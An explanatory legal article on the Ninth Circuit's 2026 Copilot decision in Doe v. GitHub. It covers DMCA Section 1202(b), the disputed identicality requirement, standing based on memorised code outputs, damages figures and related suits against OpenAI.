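# Why the Ninth Circuit held that GitHub Copilot's output is a new work under DMCA Section 1202(b)

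## Copyright notices, Section 1202(b) and the lawsuit over Copilot

In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, decided on September 16, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that a group of programmers had no claim under Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) against the makers of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The DMCA is a 1998 US statute that adapted copyright law to digital copying. The court reasoned that, on the programmers' own allegations, Copilot generates new code that never carried a copyright notice, rather than removing the notice from an existing copy of anyone's code.

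The court ruled on the complaint alone, before any trial of the facts. The judges assumed the programmers' description of Copilot was true and asked whether it amounted to a violation. The answer depended on the verbs "remove or alter" in the statute.

### The header on a function

Suppose a programmer named Jane Roe writes a small function that converts temperatures, and publishes it on GitHub under the MIT License, one of the shortest and most permissive of the open-source licences. (Open-source software is software whose authors make its source code public.) Her file might look like this:

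```
// Copyright (c) 2020 Jane Roe
// Released under the MIT License. Full terms in the file LICENSE.

function toCelsius(f) {
  return (f - 32) * 5 / 9;
}
```

The two lines behind the slashes are there for human readers and have no effect when the program runs. Both are copyright management information, or CMI. Section 1202(c) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* defines CMI with a list that covers the title of a work, the names of its author and copyright owner, any other information in a copyright notice, the terms and conditions for using the work, and numbers, symbols or links that refer to any of these. Roe's first line contains her name and copyright notice, and her second contains some of the terms and a pointer to the rest. The information counts as CMI if someone conveys it "in connection with copies" of the work, which seems broad enough to include the separate LICENSE file.

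The MIT License lets anyone use, change or sell Roe's function, provided that the copyright notice and the permission notice are "included in all copies or substantial portions of the Software" (quoted in the Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *First Amended Complaint*, 2023, for the programmers). GitHub offers thirteen licences to anyone who opens a new repository, the container for a coding project. Two give up the author's rights altogether. The lawsuit concerns code under the other eleven, including the MIT, Apache, BSD and GPL licences, which all require credit to the owner, the copyright notice and the text of the licence.

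The reason for insisting on the header is that code passes from project to project, and someone who copies Roe's function may find it in a stranger's program and never visit her page. The header tells that person whose code it is and what the licence terms are. If someone deletes it, later programmers who copy the code from that version cannot comply with the terms even if they want to. Deleting a GPL header hides more than the author's name, because the GPL also obliges anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same licence. A company that picks up GPL code without a header may build a closed product on it and breach the licence unknowingly.

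### What Section 1202(b) forbids

Congress passed the DMCA to "mitigate the problems presented by copyright enforcement in the ...", the Ninth Circuit wrote, quoting one of its earlier decisions. Section 1202 protects the labels attached to works, such as copyright notices. Anyone can make unlimited perfect copies of a digital file, so if one person deletes the notice, every copy made from that version lacks it.

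Section 1202(b) contains three separate prohibitions.

1. Paragraph (1) forbids a person to "intentionally remove or alter" CMI. Someone who opens Roe's file and deletes her two comment lines has done this. The removal must be deliberate, so an accident in converting the file would not count.
2. Paragraph (2) forbids distributing CMI, or importing it for distribution, while knowing that someone has removed or altered it without authority. The thing distributed here is the notice itself. A person who circulates the function with a header that now reads "Copyright (c) 2020 Acme", knowing that somebody swapped the name, falls under this paragraph.
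3. Paragraph (3) forbids distributing works or copies of works, importing them for distribution, or performing them in public, while knowing that someone has removed or altered their CMI without authority. This catches the person who passes on the bare function and knows that Roe's lines used to be there.

All three also require that the person act without the authority of the copyright owner or the law, and know that the act "will induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" copyright infringement. In a civil suit, having reasonable grounds to know is enough.

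A plaintiff therefore has to prove two states of mind, one about the notice and one about the consequences. The defendant must have removed the notice on purpose or known that someone else had, and must also have known, or had reasonable grounds to know, that infringement would follow or would be harder to detect. A programmer who strips the comments out of Roe's file to make it smaller for private use has acted intentionally but has little reason to expect any infringement. A programmer who finds the bare function on a forum and reposts it, with no idea that it ever had a header, does not violate paragraph (3), even if many people go on to misuse the code. The softer "reasonable grounds" standard applies only to the consequences, while paragraphs (2) and (3) require actual knowledge of the removal.

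Section 1202(b) also requires a prospective infringement, and copying a very short piece of code may not infringe. Copyright protects creative expression, and there are only so many ways to write a few lines of arithmetic. One of the programmers' first examples was a textbook function called isEven, which tests whether a number is even. In *Class action against GitHub Copilot*, Jonathan Corbet (2022) of the Linux news site LWN doubted that a slow and buggy version of it was creative enough for copyright to protect. Roe's function might be unprotected for the same reason.

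None of the three paragraphs of Section 1202(b) forbids publishing code that merely lacks a copyright notice. Paragraph (1) applies only when someone removes or alters the notice, and paragraphs (2) and (3) apply only when someone has already done so. An open-source licence, by contrast, requires anyone who copies the code to include the notice, so omitting it is a breach even if nobody deleted anything. Most of the difficulty in the Copilot case comes from this difference.

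### Copilot and the people who sued

Copilot runs inside a programmer's code editor and sends what the programmer types to Microsoft's servers as a prompt. A version of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, which the companies modified for Copilot, returns a continuation. The Ninth Circuit saw no difference between Codex and Copilot that mattered to the case and called both Copilot. It took its account of how the product works from the complaint. OpenAI trained the model on billions of lines of public code, including all the public repositories on GitHub, and training fitted the model to statistical patterns in the structure of that code. Given the opening of a function, the model returns the "most statistically likely completion" based on the examples in its training data. Sometimes that completion matches an existing program nearly word for word, which engineers call memorisation. The programmers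 alleged that when this happens, the output does not include the author's notice and licence. Elsewhere in the 2023 complaint, their lawyers wrote that Copilot "finds that code for the user but excises the license terms", which suggests that it retrieves a file and removes the header, but the court relied on the statistical description.

GitHub is the world's largest host of open-source software. Microsoft bought it for $7.5 billion in 2018 and invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. GitHub and OpenAI released Copilot as a limited preview in June 2021 and opened it to individual subscribers a year later, at $10 a month. GitHub, Microsoft, OpenAI and several OpenAI affiliates are defendants in the lawsuit.

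The plaintiffs are programmers who published code on GitHub under the open-source licences and are suing under the pseudonyms J. Doe 1 to 5. Their lawyers filed the first complaint on November 3, 2022, in the federal district court in San Francisco. *We've filed a lawsuit challenging GitHub Copilot* (2022), by Matthew Butterick, one of those lawyers, described the case as the first US class action, as far as the team knew, over the training and output of AI systems. In a class action, a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. These plaintiffs sued for every copyright owner living in the United States who had kept code under one of the eleven licences in a public GitHub repository at any time since the start of 2015. Butterick thought the class might include millions of people.

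The programmers did not sue for copyright infringement, even though, as Corbet remarked, people normally treat a breach of a free-software licence as a copyright violation and not as a breach of contract. Much of the reason is in the 2023 complaint. GitHub's former chief executive, Nat Friedman, had said when Copilot came out that training on public data was fair use, the doctrine that excuses some copying without permission. The programmers' lawyers answered that fair use is a defence to infringement but not to the claims in the suit. They hoped to keep the defendants' best argument out of the case by suing under the DMCA and for breach of contract.

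That may have been too optimistic about the DMCA. Section 1202(b) requires an infringement that the missing notice will help or hide, so a defendant could argue that fair use leaves no infringement to hide, or that a fair user acts with the authority of the law. The Ninth Circuit decided the case on other grounds.

Registration may also have influenced the plaintiffs' choice of claim. Section 411 of the copyright title bars the owner of a US work from suing for infringement before registering the work or being refused registration, and people who give code away have little reason to register it. Section 1203, which governs lawsuits under the DMCA, lets "any person injured" by a violation sue without registering.

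The contract claims treat the open-source licence as a bargain in which others may use the code in return for attribution. In the 2023 version of the complaint, the programmers pleaded one claim over the open-source licences and another over GitHub's own policies. Under GitHub's terms of service, users keep ownership of what they upload, while GitHub may store, parse and display it and make incidental copies to provide and improve the service. An informal case summary from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, gives these details. The programmers argued from the start that giving their code to Copilot's customers went beyond GitHub's terms.

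The original complaint also included claims of fraud, negligence, unfair competition and violations of California's privacy statute. District Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the complaint in May 2023. According to *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, a summary by Knowing Machines, a research project on AI training data, the claims under paragraphs (1) and (3) of Section 1202(b) survived that ruling, as did the claim for breach of the open-source licences, but the claim under paragraph (2) did not. The programmers amended their complaint, still avoiding a claim of copyright infringement. According to WIPO, Tigar dismissed the claims for negligence, unjust enrichment, unfair competition and interference with business prospects in January 2024, because Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces state-law claims that cover the same ground as copyright.

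After two rounds of this, one DMCA claim and two contract claims remained. Tigar later dismissed the DMCA claim as well, because the programmers had not alleged that Copilot produced identical copies of their work. They appealed that dismissal to the Ninth Circuit.

### Nine billion dollars

The DMCA claim was worth pursuing because of the damages available. Under Section 1203 of the U.S. Code, *Civil remedies*, a plaintiff need not prove a financial loss. At any time before final judgment, the plaintiff may choose statutory damages, which the court sets at $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation of Section 1202. The range for breaking a digital lock, the DMCA's other main offence, is $200 to $2,500, so the maximum for that offence is ordinarily the minimum for a Section 1202 violation. A court can reduce the total if the defendant had no reason to suspect a violation, and can up to triple it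 if the defendant offends again within three years of a judgment.

The 2022 complaint, in a passage Corbet quotes, calculated damages by applying that $2,500 minimum to three violations for each Copilot user. TechRadar's *Microsoft is being sued over Github Copilot piracy* lists the three as missing attribution, a missing copyright notice and missing licence terms. Microsoft had reported 1.2 million users in June 2022, which makes 3.6 million violations and $9 billion in damages, more than Microsoft had paid for GitHub. At the top of the statutory range, the total would have been $90 billion.

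The figure is based on the assumptions that every user had received at least one piece of licensed code without its notice, and that a single output with three things missing counts as three violations. In the 2023 complaint, the lawyers still counted three violations per output but assumed that only 1% of users had ever received such code, and only once each. The last row below shows the result with the same 1% but one violation per output.

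| Assumption | Outputs | Violations | At $2,500 each | At $25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 complaint: every user, three violations per output | 1,200,000 | 3,600,000 | $9 billion | $90 billion |
| 2023 complaint: 1% of users, three violations per output | 12,000 | 36,000 | $90 million | $900 million |
| 1% of users, one violation per output | 12,000 | 12,000 | $30 million | $300 million |

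The lawyers called their 2023 figure an extreme underestimate, and they had a point about frequency. GitHub's own research had found that about 1% of Copilot's suggestions may contain a match with training code longer than roughly 150 characters, and a working programmer sees a great many suggestions. But a match of 150 characters is only a few lines, which may be boilerplate that nobody owns, and a match alone doesn't prove either of the required states of mind. The lawyers also counted three violations per snippet. Section 1203 sets damages "for each violation" and leaves open whether one snippet without its copyright notice is one violation or several. These numbers can't produce a realistic estimate of the award, but they show why the defendants had to take even the smallest version of the claim seriously.

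Not everyone on the programmers' side liked the sums involved. Corbet pointed to the Software Freedom Conservancy, an open-source advocacy group, which holds that people who enforce free-software licences should seek compliance rather than money. He feared that a multi-billion-dollar win would draw in more lawyers and scare companies away from free software. The complaint did ask for compliance first, through an injunction that would make Copilot supply the attribution and licence with the code. Section 1203 lets courts grant such injunctions, and in a final judgment a court may also order the modification or destruction of a product involved in a violation.

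Contract law has no equivalent of the $2,500 minimum, so a programmer who gave the code away for free would have to show how much money they lost because the credit line was missing.

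## What the programmers alleged, and why it gave them standing

To seek damages, the programmers first had to show that Copilot had injured them. Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, so a plaintiff needs standing to sue. Standing requires a concrete and personal injury that has already happened or is sufficiently likely to happen. The defendant must have caused the injury, and a court order must be able to remedy it. Plaintiffs need standing for each remedy they seek, which means showing a past injury for damages and a serious enough risk of future injury for an injunction.

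The programmers' lawyers alleged in November 2022 that Copilot's training data included their clients' code and that about 1% of its suggestions matched something in that data. They gave no example of a match with a client's own code. Judge Tigar therefore found no past injury and denied standing for damages in May 2023, as he recounts in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He let the request for an injunction proceed because he found "at least a substantial risk" that Copilot would reproduce the plaintiffs' code in future.

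The two halves of that ruling are in tension. A 1% match rate across more than a million users makes further matches almost certain, but it does not show whose code Copilot will reproduce or whose it already has. The defendants pressed that objection for the next three years.

### What Copilot returned

The programmers responded by typing parts of their own published files into Copilot and recording its output. The Joseph Saveri Law Firm set out the results in the amended complaint of June 2023, which also added Doe 5 as a plaintiff.

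| Plaintiff and licence | Prompt | Copilot's suggestion | Stated difference from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doe 2, GPL | The first few lines of the code | A continuation | "Cosmetic" changes |
| Doe 1, MIT | 22 lines of a 54-line passage | 18 more lines | Modified code with some new mistakes; comments almost verbatim |
| Doe 5, MIT, first file | One complete test and the name of the second | The second test | One change with no effect on how the code works |
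| Doe 5, first file, continued | As above, with the name of the third test added | The third test | Two changes with no effect on how the code works |
| Doe 5, MIT, second file | One complete test and the name of the second | The second test | None |
| Doe 5, second file, continued | As above, with the name of the third test added | The third test | Line breaks |

The line counts for Doe 1 come from *Response Brief for Defendants-Appellees GitHub, Inc. and Microsoft Corporation* (GitHub and Microsoft, 2025), where the defendants counted the lines to show how much of the file the programmers had to type before Copilot returned anything similar.

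The lawyers had to show that Copilot reproduced this code from its training data and had not arrived at something similar independently. For Doe 2, they alleged that the arrangement of the code appears in only one place on GitHub. For Doe 1, they pointed to features that appear in no other source file on GitHub, and to the comments. A program's function does not dictate the wording of its comments, so if Copilot reproduces them almost word for word, that is good evidence of memorisation.

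Doe 5's examples are harder to judge. They consist of tests, which are short routines that check whether the rest of a program works. Tests in the same file tend to resemble each other. If Jane Roe had written some for her temperature function, they might look like this:

```
test("freezing point", () => {
  expect(toCelsius(32)).toBe(0);
});

test("boiling point", () => {
  expect(toCelsius(212)).toBe(100);
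});
```

Anyone who has the first test and the name "boiling point" can write the second without having seen Roe's file, so a perfect match would prove very little. Doe 5's tests may be much more distinctive than these, but the public record doesn't show whether they are, because the lawyers blacked out the code.

They also redacted what each file does, the prompts, the outputs, and most of the phrases that state how the outputs differed. In the key sentence about Doe 2, they call the suggestion identical "except that" and redact what follows. They then state that the differences are cosmetic and the code works the same way. Tigar had the sealed version and described the changes as differences in word choice. The redactions are justified because anyone could identify a pseudonymous programmer by searching GitHub for the code. But they leave outsiders to rely on the parties' descriptions.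 The programmers' lawyers described Doe 2's output as nearly verbatim, while GitHub and Microsoft described the outputs as short, modified snippets.

Both amended complaints also list outputs that reproduced other people's work, including code from the video game *Quake III* and code by Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University. These examples support the general claim that Copilot memorises code, but they could not give the Does standing, because the named plaintiffs in a class action must have been injured themselves.

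### An injury the plaintiffs had brought about

The defendants replied that the programmers had manufactured their own injury. They relied on *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), in which the plaintiffs feared that the US government would intercept their international communications and spent money to protect them. The Supreme Court held that those plaintiffs could not create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that might never happen.

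Tigar rejected the comparison in January 2024. He reasoned that the plaintiffs in *Clapper* had reacted to a hypothetical harm, whereas Copilot had actually returned the programmers' code without the notices. He also reasoned that a person who seeks out unlawful treatment and receives it can still be injured by it, citing a 2022 case in which the Supreme Court let Senator Ted Cruz challenge a campaign finance rule he had deliberately triggered, and a 1982 case about a tester in a housing discrimination suit.

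The defendants also argued that no ordinary user would type such prompts, and that nobody had reason to want this code. "Maybe so," Tigar wrote, but he thought Article III did not require the programmers to disprove either point to seek damages. He also rejected the objection that the programmers might have generated their examples after filing suit, because they had done so before filing the amended complaint, which replaced the original.

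Does 1, 2 and 5 therefore gained standing to seek damages. Does 3 and 4 still had no example of Copilot outputting their own code, so Tigar permanently dismissed their request for damages, leaving only their request for an injunction.

In the same order, however, Tigar dismissed all five programmers' DMCA claim because the outputs were not identical to the originals. The programmers had needed the examples to prove an injury, but the examples came with a list of differences between the outputs and the originals.

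### From "verbatim" to "identical"

Tigar allowed the programmers to amend once more, and their lawyers filed the *Second Amended Complaint* (2024) that month. They changed the text around the examples but kept the examples and their headings. Since June 2023, the lawyers had described the output as "essentially verbatim" in two of the headings and "modified" in the other two.

In 2023 the programmers wrote that Copilot's output is "often a verbatim copy" and "even more often" a modification. In 2024 they changed the first phrase to "often a verbatim, i.e., identical copy". GitHub had conceded that Copilot reproduces passages of code, and the programmers now called those passages "identical". They made these edits in response to the ruling and used its wording.

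In the 2023 version, the same paragraph ended by calling the modified outputs an enormous set of "license breaches and DMCA violations". The lawyers cut "and DMCA violations" from the 2024 version. They seem to have accepted that, in Tigar's court, modified code could support only the contract claims. That would also explain why they kept the damaging statement that modifications are more common than copies. The statement helps the contract claims, because open-source licences require attribution for modified code too.

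The remaining additions were meant to show that identical output was likely, even though the programmers had not produced much of it. The lawyers cited research on memorisation and pointed to Copilot's duplicate filter, which users can set to block suggestions that match about 150 characters of public code. In 2023 the lawyers had dismissed the filter as "essentially worthless" because it misses modified copies. In 2024 they repeated that criticism, but added that GitHub would have no reason to offer the filter unless Copilot sometimes produced exact matches. They alleged "a substantial risk, if not certainty" of identical output in future, which echoes Tigar's phrase from the 2023 standing ruling.

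This is a fair inference about Copilot in general, but it adds nothing about the five plaintiffs. In June 2024 Tigar ruled that the new allegations "fare no better", as Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed* reported, and dismissed the DMCA claim for good.

By then, according to GitHub and Microsoft, the programmers had also dropped their request for damages under Section 1202. If so, they were no longer seeking billions of dollars when the case reached the Ninth Circuit, and their standing depended on the risk of future injury that an injunction would prevent.

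### Whose code is in the 1%?

The programmers appealed only on whether Section 1202(b) requires an identical copy. The Ninth Circuit had to consider standing first, because a federal court without jurisdiction cannot decide what the statute means. GitHub and Microsoft's first argument was that the programmers lacked standing.

They called the injury hypothetical. The programmers themselves said that Copilot relies on statistical patterns, but they had not alleged that the Does' code was common enough to form one. Copilot might match something in its training data 1% of the time, but the programmers gave no reason to expect those matches to include their own code. The only known matches to their code were ones the programmers had produced themselves by "typing their own code character-for-character as a prompt".

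In *Reply of Doe*, the programmers' lawyers (Panuccio, Ezray, Morales and colleagues, 2025) answered that Copilot was processing more than 400 million queries a day by 2025, so a 1% match rate would mean more than 1.4 billion matches a year. They compared the tests to a credit check after a data breach, which confirms that a person's details have been misused but does not cause the misuse. They also denied that the prompts were artificial, arguing that programmers routinely give Copilot an existing function to complete.

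The comparison with a credit check works well for showing whether Copilot can reproduce the code, but less well for showing how likely it is to do so when someone other than the author is typing. The 1.4 billion matches a year probably do not fall evenly across the training data. If they did, most programmers could expect a match to their own code before long. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, a study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that the programmers cited, found that models reproduce a passage more readily when the training data contains many duplicates of it and when the prompt is longer. Doe 2's code appears in one place on GitHub, and Doe 1's output followed a 22-line prompt. The uniqueness that made these examples convincing evidence of copying also makes a chance repetition less likely. A stranger who types 22 lines of Doe 1's file most likely has the file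 open already, perhaps with the copyright notice at the top.

Still, at such an early stage the programmers only had to allege this plausibly, not prove it, and the Ninth Circuit concluded that they had alleged a substantial risk of injury. Judge Eric Miller's opinion describes that injury as a possibility. The programmers "believe that Copilot and Codex may reproduce their code", and allege that this would violate Section 1202(b) "were that to happen".

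The programmers' DMCA claim could not proceed without standing, so the ruling that they had standing allowed the court to consider the claim on the merits, where it rejected it. If GitHub and Microsoft had won on standing, the claim would have failed without an appellate decision on what "remove or alter" means.

### Raw Story v. OpenAI

Raw Story and AlterNet, two online news publishers, had a harder time with standing because they had no outputs to show. They sued OpenAI in New York in February 2024, alleging that the company had removed authors' names, titles and other CMI from their articles before training ChatGPT on them. As Tigar noted in 2023, the Copilot programmers, by contrast, had not claimed that the use of their code for training injured them.

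Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the publishers' case in November 2024. According to Debevoise's *Journalists' Lack of Harm Fatal to DMCA Claims Against AI Developer* (2024), she reasoned that they could not allege that ChatGPT had reproduced or distributed an article without its CMI, and that use in training alone was not the kind of harm Section 1202 addresses. The Copilot programmers' lawyers distinguished their own case by citing examples and a match rate, which Raw Story did not have.

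Three months later, Judge Jed Rakoff of the same court disagreed with McMahon and found that The Intercept, also a news publisher, had standing to bring a similar claim against OpenAI. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media Inc v Open AI Inc* (2025), he reasoned that although the right to keep CMI attached is fairly new, violating it causes the same kind of harm that courts have long recognised in copyright suits. A copyright owner can sue over an unauthorised copy even if it is never distributed, and on Rakoff's view the owner of an article stripped of its CMI can likewise sue before anyone publishes it.

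Raw Story and AlterNet asked the trial court to reconsider, pointing out that every other group of plaintiffs in the combined litigation against OpenAI had kept its standing on such claims. Judge Sidney Stein refused in June 2025, and the two outlets appealed to the Second Circuit, which covers New York. *2nd Circ. Judge Unimpressed By OpenAI's IP Suit Stance* (Keller, 2026) reported that, at the argument on March 18, 2026, one judge was surprised that OpenAI's lawyer could not say whether its system had copied the articles while removing their CMI.

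On December 4, 2026, the Second Circuit held, by two votes to one, that the publishers had plausibly alleged a real injury, and it sent the case back to the trial court (Faisal, 2026, *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*). The publishers may now revise their complaint (Libnanews, 2026, *Droit d’auteur*). The court did not decide whether the training was lawful.

Both appeals courts have let plaintiffs sue AI developers under Section 1202(b), but for different injuries. The Ninth Circuit accepted the risk that Copilot would output code without its notice. The Second Circuit accepted an allegation that OpenAI had removed the notices from its training material, so standing there doesn't depend on how often the model reproduces that material. Neither finding on standing means that the defendant broke the law.

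### How the complaint described Copilot

To establish a risk of future output, the programmers had to explain how Copilot produces code. Some of their allegations sounded like claims of removal. In July 2021, soon after its launch, Copilot sometimes emitted licence text and copyright notices along with code. GitHub reported that it had once suggested starting an empty file with the GPL, which had appeared more than 700,000 times in training. Copilot no longer regularly emitted such text, and the lawyers alleged that the companies had altered it to prevent this.

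But the programmers could not say how the notices were removed. It might have happened before training or at the moment of output, and Saveri, Young, Butterick and colleagues (2025) conceded in *Appellants' Opening Brief* that the method was "not yet fully clear". The notices in Copilot's early output were also not always accurate. One would expect such errors from a program that predicts a header the same way it predicts the code below it, but they are hard to explain if the program fetches a file with its header attached.

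The lawyers' explanation for the cosmetic differences also suggests that Copilot generates text rather than copying stored files. They alleged that GitHub had tuned Copilot's "temperature", a setting that controls how much a model's output varies, to produce slightly altered copies that would get past the duplicate filter. They meant to accuse GitHub of concealment, but temperature affects how a model chooses each next piece of text. A program that copied a stored file and deleted the first two lines would have no use for such a setting.

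None of this weakened the programmers' standing, which required only a substantial risk that their code would appear without its notices. But it mattered a great deal under Section 1202(b)(1). That provision also requires that someone remove or alter a notice, and the complaint described a system that writes each suggestion from scratch.

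## The dispute over whether the copy must be identical

Judge Tigar dismissed the DMCA claim without deciding how Copilot produces its suggestions. He compared the suggestions with the programmers' code, found differences, and applied the identicality requirement. This requires a Section 1202(b) plaintiff to point to a copy that matches the original in everything except the missing CMI. If someone deletes Jane Roe's header and republishes her temperature function, she may have a claim, but under a strict version of the rule she has none if that person also renames the function.

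District judges read a requirement that the copy be identical into Section 1202(b), although the word "identical" does not appear there. By the time the Copilot case reached the Ninth Circuit, they openly disagreed about whether the requirement was justified.

### From lecture notes to engagement rings

In its brief to the Ninth Circuit, OpenAI (2025) relied on cases in which the defendant had used the plaintiff's work to make something of its own. In *Faulkner Press v. Class Notes* (2010), a company sold notes from a college course, and the notes repeated material from an electronic textbook without its copyright information. A federal court in Florida rejected the Section 1202(b) claim because the company had not removed anything from the textbook itself. In *Falkner v. General Motors* (2018), a photographer took a picture of a Cadillac in front of a mural that covered two walls of a parking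 garage. The artist's signature was outside the frame, and a court in California held that leaving it out of the picture was different from removing it.

Neither court required an identical copy. That requirement comes mainly from a case about engagement rings, *Kirk Kara v. Western Stone & Metal* (2020). The plaintiff engraved its CMI inside its rings and accused a competitor of selling similar rings without the engraving. The judge concluded from side-by-side photographs of the two rings that the competitor had not removed the engraving from an exact copy. That was a reasonable inference, since a jeweller who makes a lookalike from scratch has no engraving to remove. But the judge also wrote, more generally, that "no DMCA violation exists where the works are not identical", and other judges began to repeat that statement.

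One of them applied it to written comparisons of cars in *Advanta-STAR v. Search Optics* (2023). The evidence suggested that the defendants had copied many paragraphs word for word. This was enough for a copyright infringement claim, but the DMCA claim failed because the two comparisons were not identical.

The programmers' *Appellants' Opening Brief* argues that these precedents have little support. The decisions cited in *Kirk Kara* had not required identical copies, and later decisions mostly cited *Kirk Kara*. One of the earlier decisions, *Fischer v. Forrest* (2018), only observed that successful claims had involved works "substantially or entirely reproduced". *Nimmer on Copyright*, a standard treatise, finds "no warrant" for requiring identical copies.

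Judges who started from the words of the statute tended to reject the requirement that the copy be identical. In *ADR International v. Institute for Supply Management* (2023), a Texas court allowed a claim over copies with superficial alterations. A court in Washington, D.C., did much the same in *Real World Media v. Daily Caller* (2024), and thought it would be odd if a defendant could escape liability by distributing 99% of a work instead of all of it. In an earlier Illinois case, *GC2 v. International Game Technology* (2019), a company had received digital artwork and published an edited version without the CMI. The court rejected the company's argument that its edits had created a derivative work, leaving no original from which to remove anything.

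These two groups of cases conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI pointed out that the *Real World Media* court had expressly left open whether a derivative work or an independent recreation could violate Section 1202(b). In *GC2* the defendant edited artwork that included the notice, while in *Kirk Kara* the competitor made its own ring. A judge could decide both cases by asking whether anyone had removed a notice from an existing copy, without addressing whether the copies were identical.

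### Two dismissals and a certified question

Tigar allowed the DMCA claim to proceed in May 2023. According to the programmers' lawyers, the defendants did not argue that the copy must be identical until after that ruling, when the amended complaint had given them outputs to compare. Tigar accepted the argument in January 2024. He described the outputs, largely in the programmers' own terms, as a "modified format", a "variation" or the "functional equivalent" of their code. He dismissed the claim because of these differences, but allowed the programmers to amend it.

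On June 24, 2024, he dismissed the claim permanently. Law360 quoted him as saying that the new complaint still lacked a "single example of Copilot producing an identical copy of any work". According to GitHub and Microsoft, he also thought the programmers had not plausibly alleged that Copilot would reproduce code verbatim "through its normal operation", or that any verbatim output would be more than "short and common boilerplate functions".

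The first of these findings is hard to reconcile with one of Doe 5's examples, in which Copilot had returned a test with no stated difference from the original. The explanation may be that the defendants had also argued that only a complete copy counts. On that view, a perfect match to one test in a longer file is not an identical copy of the work. The rule was therefore unclear both about how close the match must be and about whether a judge should compare the output with a file, a function or a few lines.

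The contract claims were still pending, so the programmers would normally have had to wait until the case ended to appeal. Federal law allows an earlier, interlocutory appeal on a controlling legal question if the trial judge certifies it and the appeals court agrees to take it. On September 27, 2024, Tigar certified the question of whether paragraphs (1) and (3) of Section 1202(b) "impose an identicality requirement". He cited the conflicting decisions and the lack of controlling Ninth Circuit precedent, and paused the rest of the case. *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* (Sinatra, 2024) describes it as one of the first questions about AI that a district court had certified in this way. The Ninth Circuit accepted the appeal on December 19.

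### The programmers' case: text, context and purpose

The programmers' best and simplest argument was that a violation of paragraph (1) is complete once somebody removes or alters CMI with the required state of mind. Changing or deleting other parts of the work afterward does not restore the CMI.

The plaintiffs' lawyers also made a less convincing argument from the word "copies". Copyright law defines copies as material objects that contain a work and from which people can perceive it. They combined this definition with decades of cases in which courts had treated close imitation as copying. In 1930, for example, Judge Learned Hand wrote that if the law protected only the literal text, a plagiarist would "escape by immaterial variations".

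OpenAI answered that its opponents had confused copies with copying. In the statute, a copy is an object such as a book or a file, and a sculptor's only statue is a "copy" even if nobody ever reproduces it. Copying, in an infringement case, is imitating somebody's expression. OpenAI was right about this distinction, but it does not support the identicality requirement. If a copy is just an object that contains the work, a judge cannot tell from the word "copies" how closely one object must match another.

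The programmers also relied on the surrounding provisions. Congress used the phrase "identical copy" in Section 1201, immediately before the section on CMI, and "exact copies" and "complete copies" elsewhere in the copyright title, so it evidently knew how to require an exact match. The DMCA also protects technicians who switch on a computer to repair it, because starting the machine loads software into its working memory and courts had held that this makes a copy. Since often only part of a program fits in memory at once, the lawyers inferred that Congress regarded part of a program as a copy too.

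The lawyers also argued from the law's purpose. The state-of-mind requirements confine Section 1202(b) to deliberate wrongdoers, who are also the people most likely to think of changing a word to avoid liability. The lawyers imagined a publisher that strips the CMI from George Orwell's *1984* and changes the first sentence's full stop to an exclamation mark, and a studio that strips the CMI from *Star Wars* and changes the typeface of the opening text. A technology company could take several million lines of a rival's code, delete every notice, and pay an amateur to rewrite one or two lines. Under a strict identicality rule, none of them would violate Section 1202(b).

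### The defendants abandon the strict rule

Neither group of defendants defended those results. OpenAI called the strict rule a "strawman" and described identicality as a rule of thumb, because removing the CMI from a work usually leaves the rest identical to the original, while making a new work usually introduces differences. GitHub and Microsoft proposed treating a lack of identicality as a "weighty factor" that would often decide the case.

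The strawman charge was unfair, because the defendants had once made the argument themselves. The programmers' *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025) quoted an earlier filing in which they had told Tigar that plaintiffs have a claim "only when CMI is removed or altered from an identical copy". Tigar had dismissed the claim on that ground and then certified a question about it. The brief argued that since everybody now agreed that the copy need not be identical, the Ninth Circuit should reverse and send the case back. GitHub and Microsoft replied that a trial judge certifies an order and not merely a question, so the appeals court could uphold the dismissal for any reason they had properly raised in the trial court.

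They argued that a violation of Section 1202(b) requires somebody to remove CMI from a work that already exists. OpenAI used a will to illustrate the difference between removing and omitting. A grandchild who is removed from a will was once in it, but a niece who is left out may never have been. Similarly, someone who downloads a photograph and deletes its metadata has removed CMI, but someone who takes a new photograph of the same scene has not.

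On this reading, similarity alone does not determine whether someone has removed CMI. A vandal who draws a moustache on a portrait and strips off the artist's signature has removed CMI, although the portrait no longer matches the original. A visitor who photographs a painting and publishes the picture without the gallery's label has not, even if the photograph is perfect. The table applies both rules to these cases and to Roe's function. Where a rule does not block the claim, the plaintiff must still prove its other elements, including the defendant's state of mind.

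| What happens | Does strict identicality block the claim? | Does the removal reading block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes Roe's header and republishes the function unchanged | No | No |
| Someone deletes the header and renames the function | Yes | No |
| A visitor photographs a painting perfectly and leaves out the label | No | Yes |
| A programmer writes a different function after studying Roe's | Yes | Yes |
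| A model generates Roe's function word for word, without ever producing the header | No | Yes |

GitHub and Microsoft tied the same argument to the definition of CMI, which covers information conveyed with copies of a work. The title page of a *Twilight* novel is attached to particular books. A fan who writes a new vampire story with elements of *Twilight* may infringe the copyright, but the fan's manuscript never had that title page, so there was nothing to remove. The companies argued that Copilot's suggestions likewise never had CMI to remove because, by the programmers' own account, Copilot generates them from statistical patterns.

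The defendants also argued that the opposite reading would turn most infringement into a DMCA violation, because most infringing works lack the original author's CMI. Under that reading, OpenAI argued, Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams would have violated the DMCA by releasing "Blurred Lines" without crediting Marvin Gaye. Congress expressly created a narrow right of attribution for certain works of visual art, so it seems unlikely that it created a much broader one in 1998 by using the word "remove".

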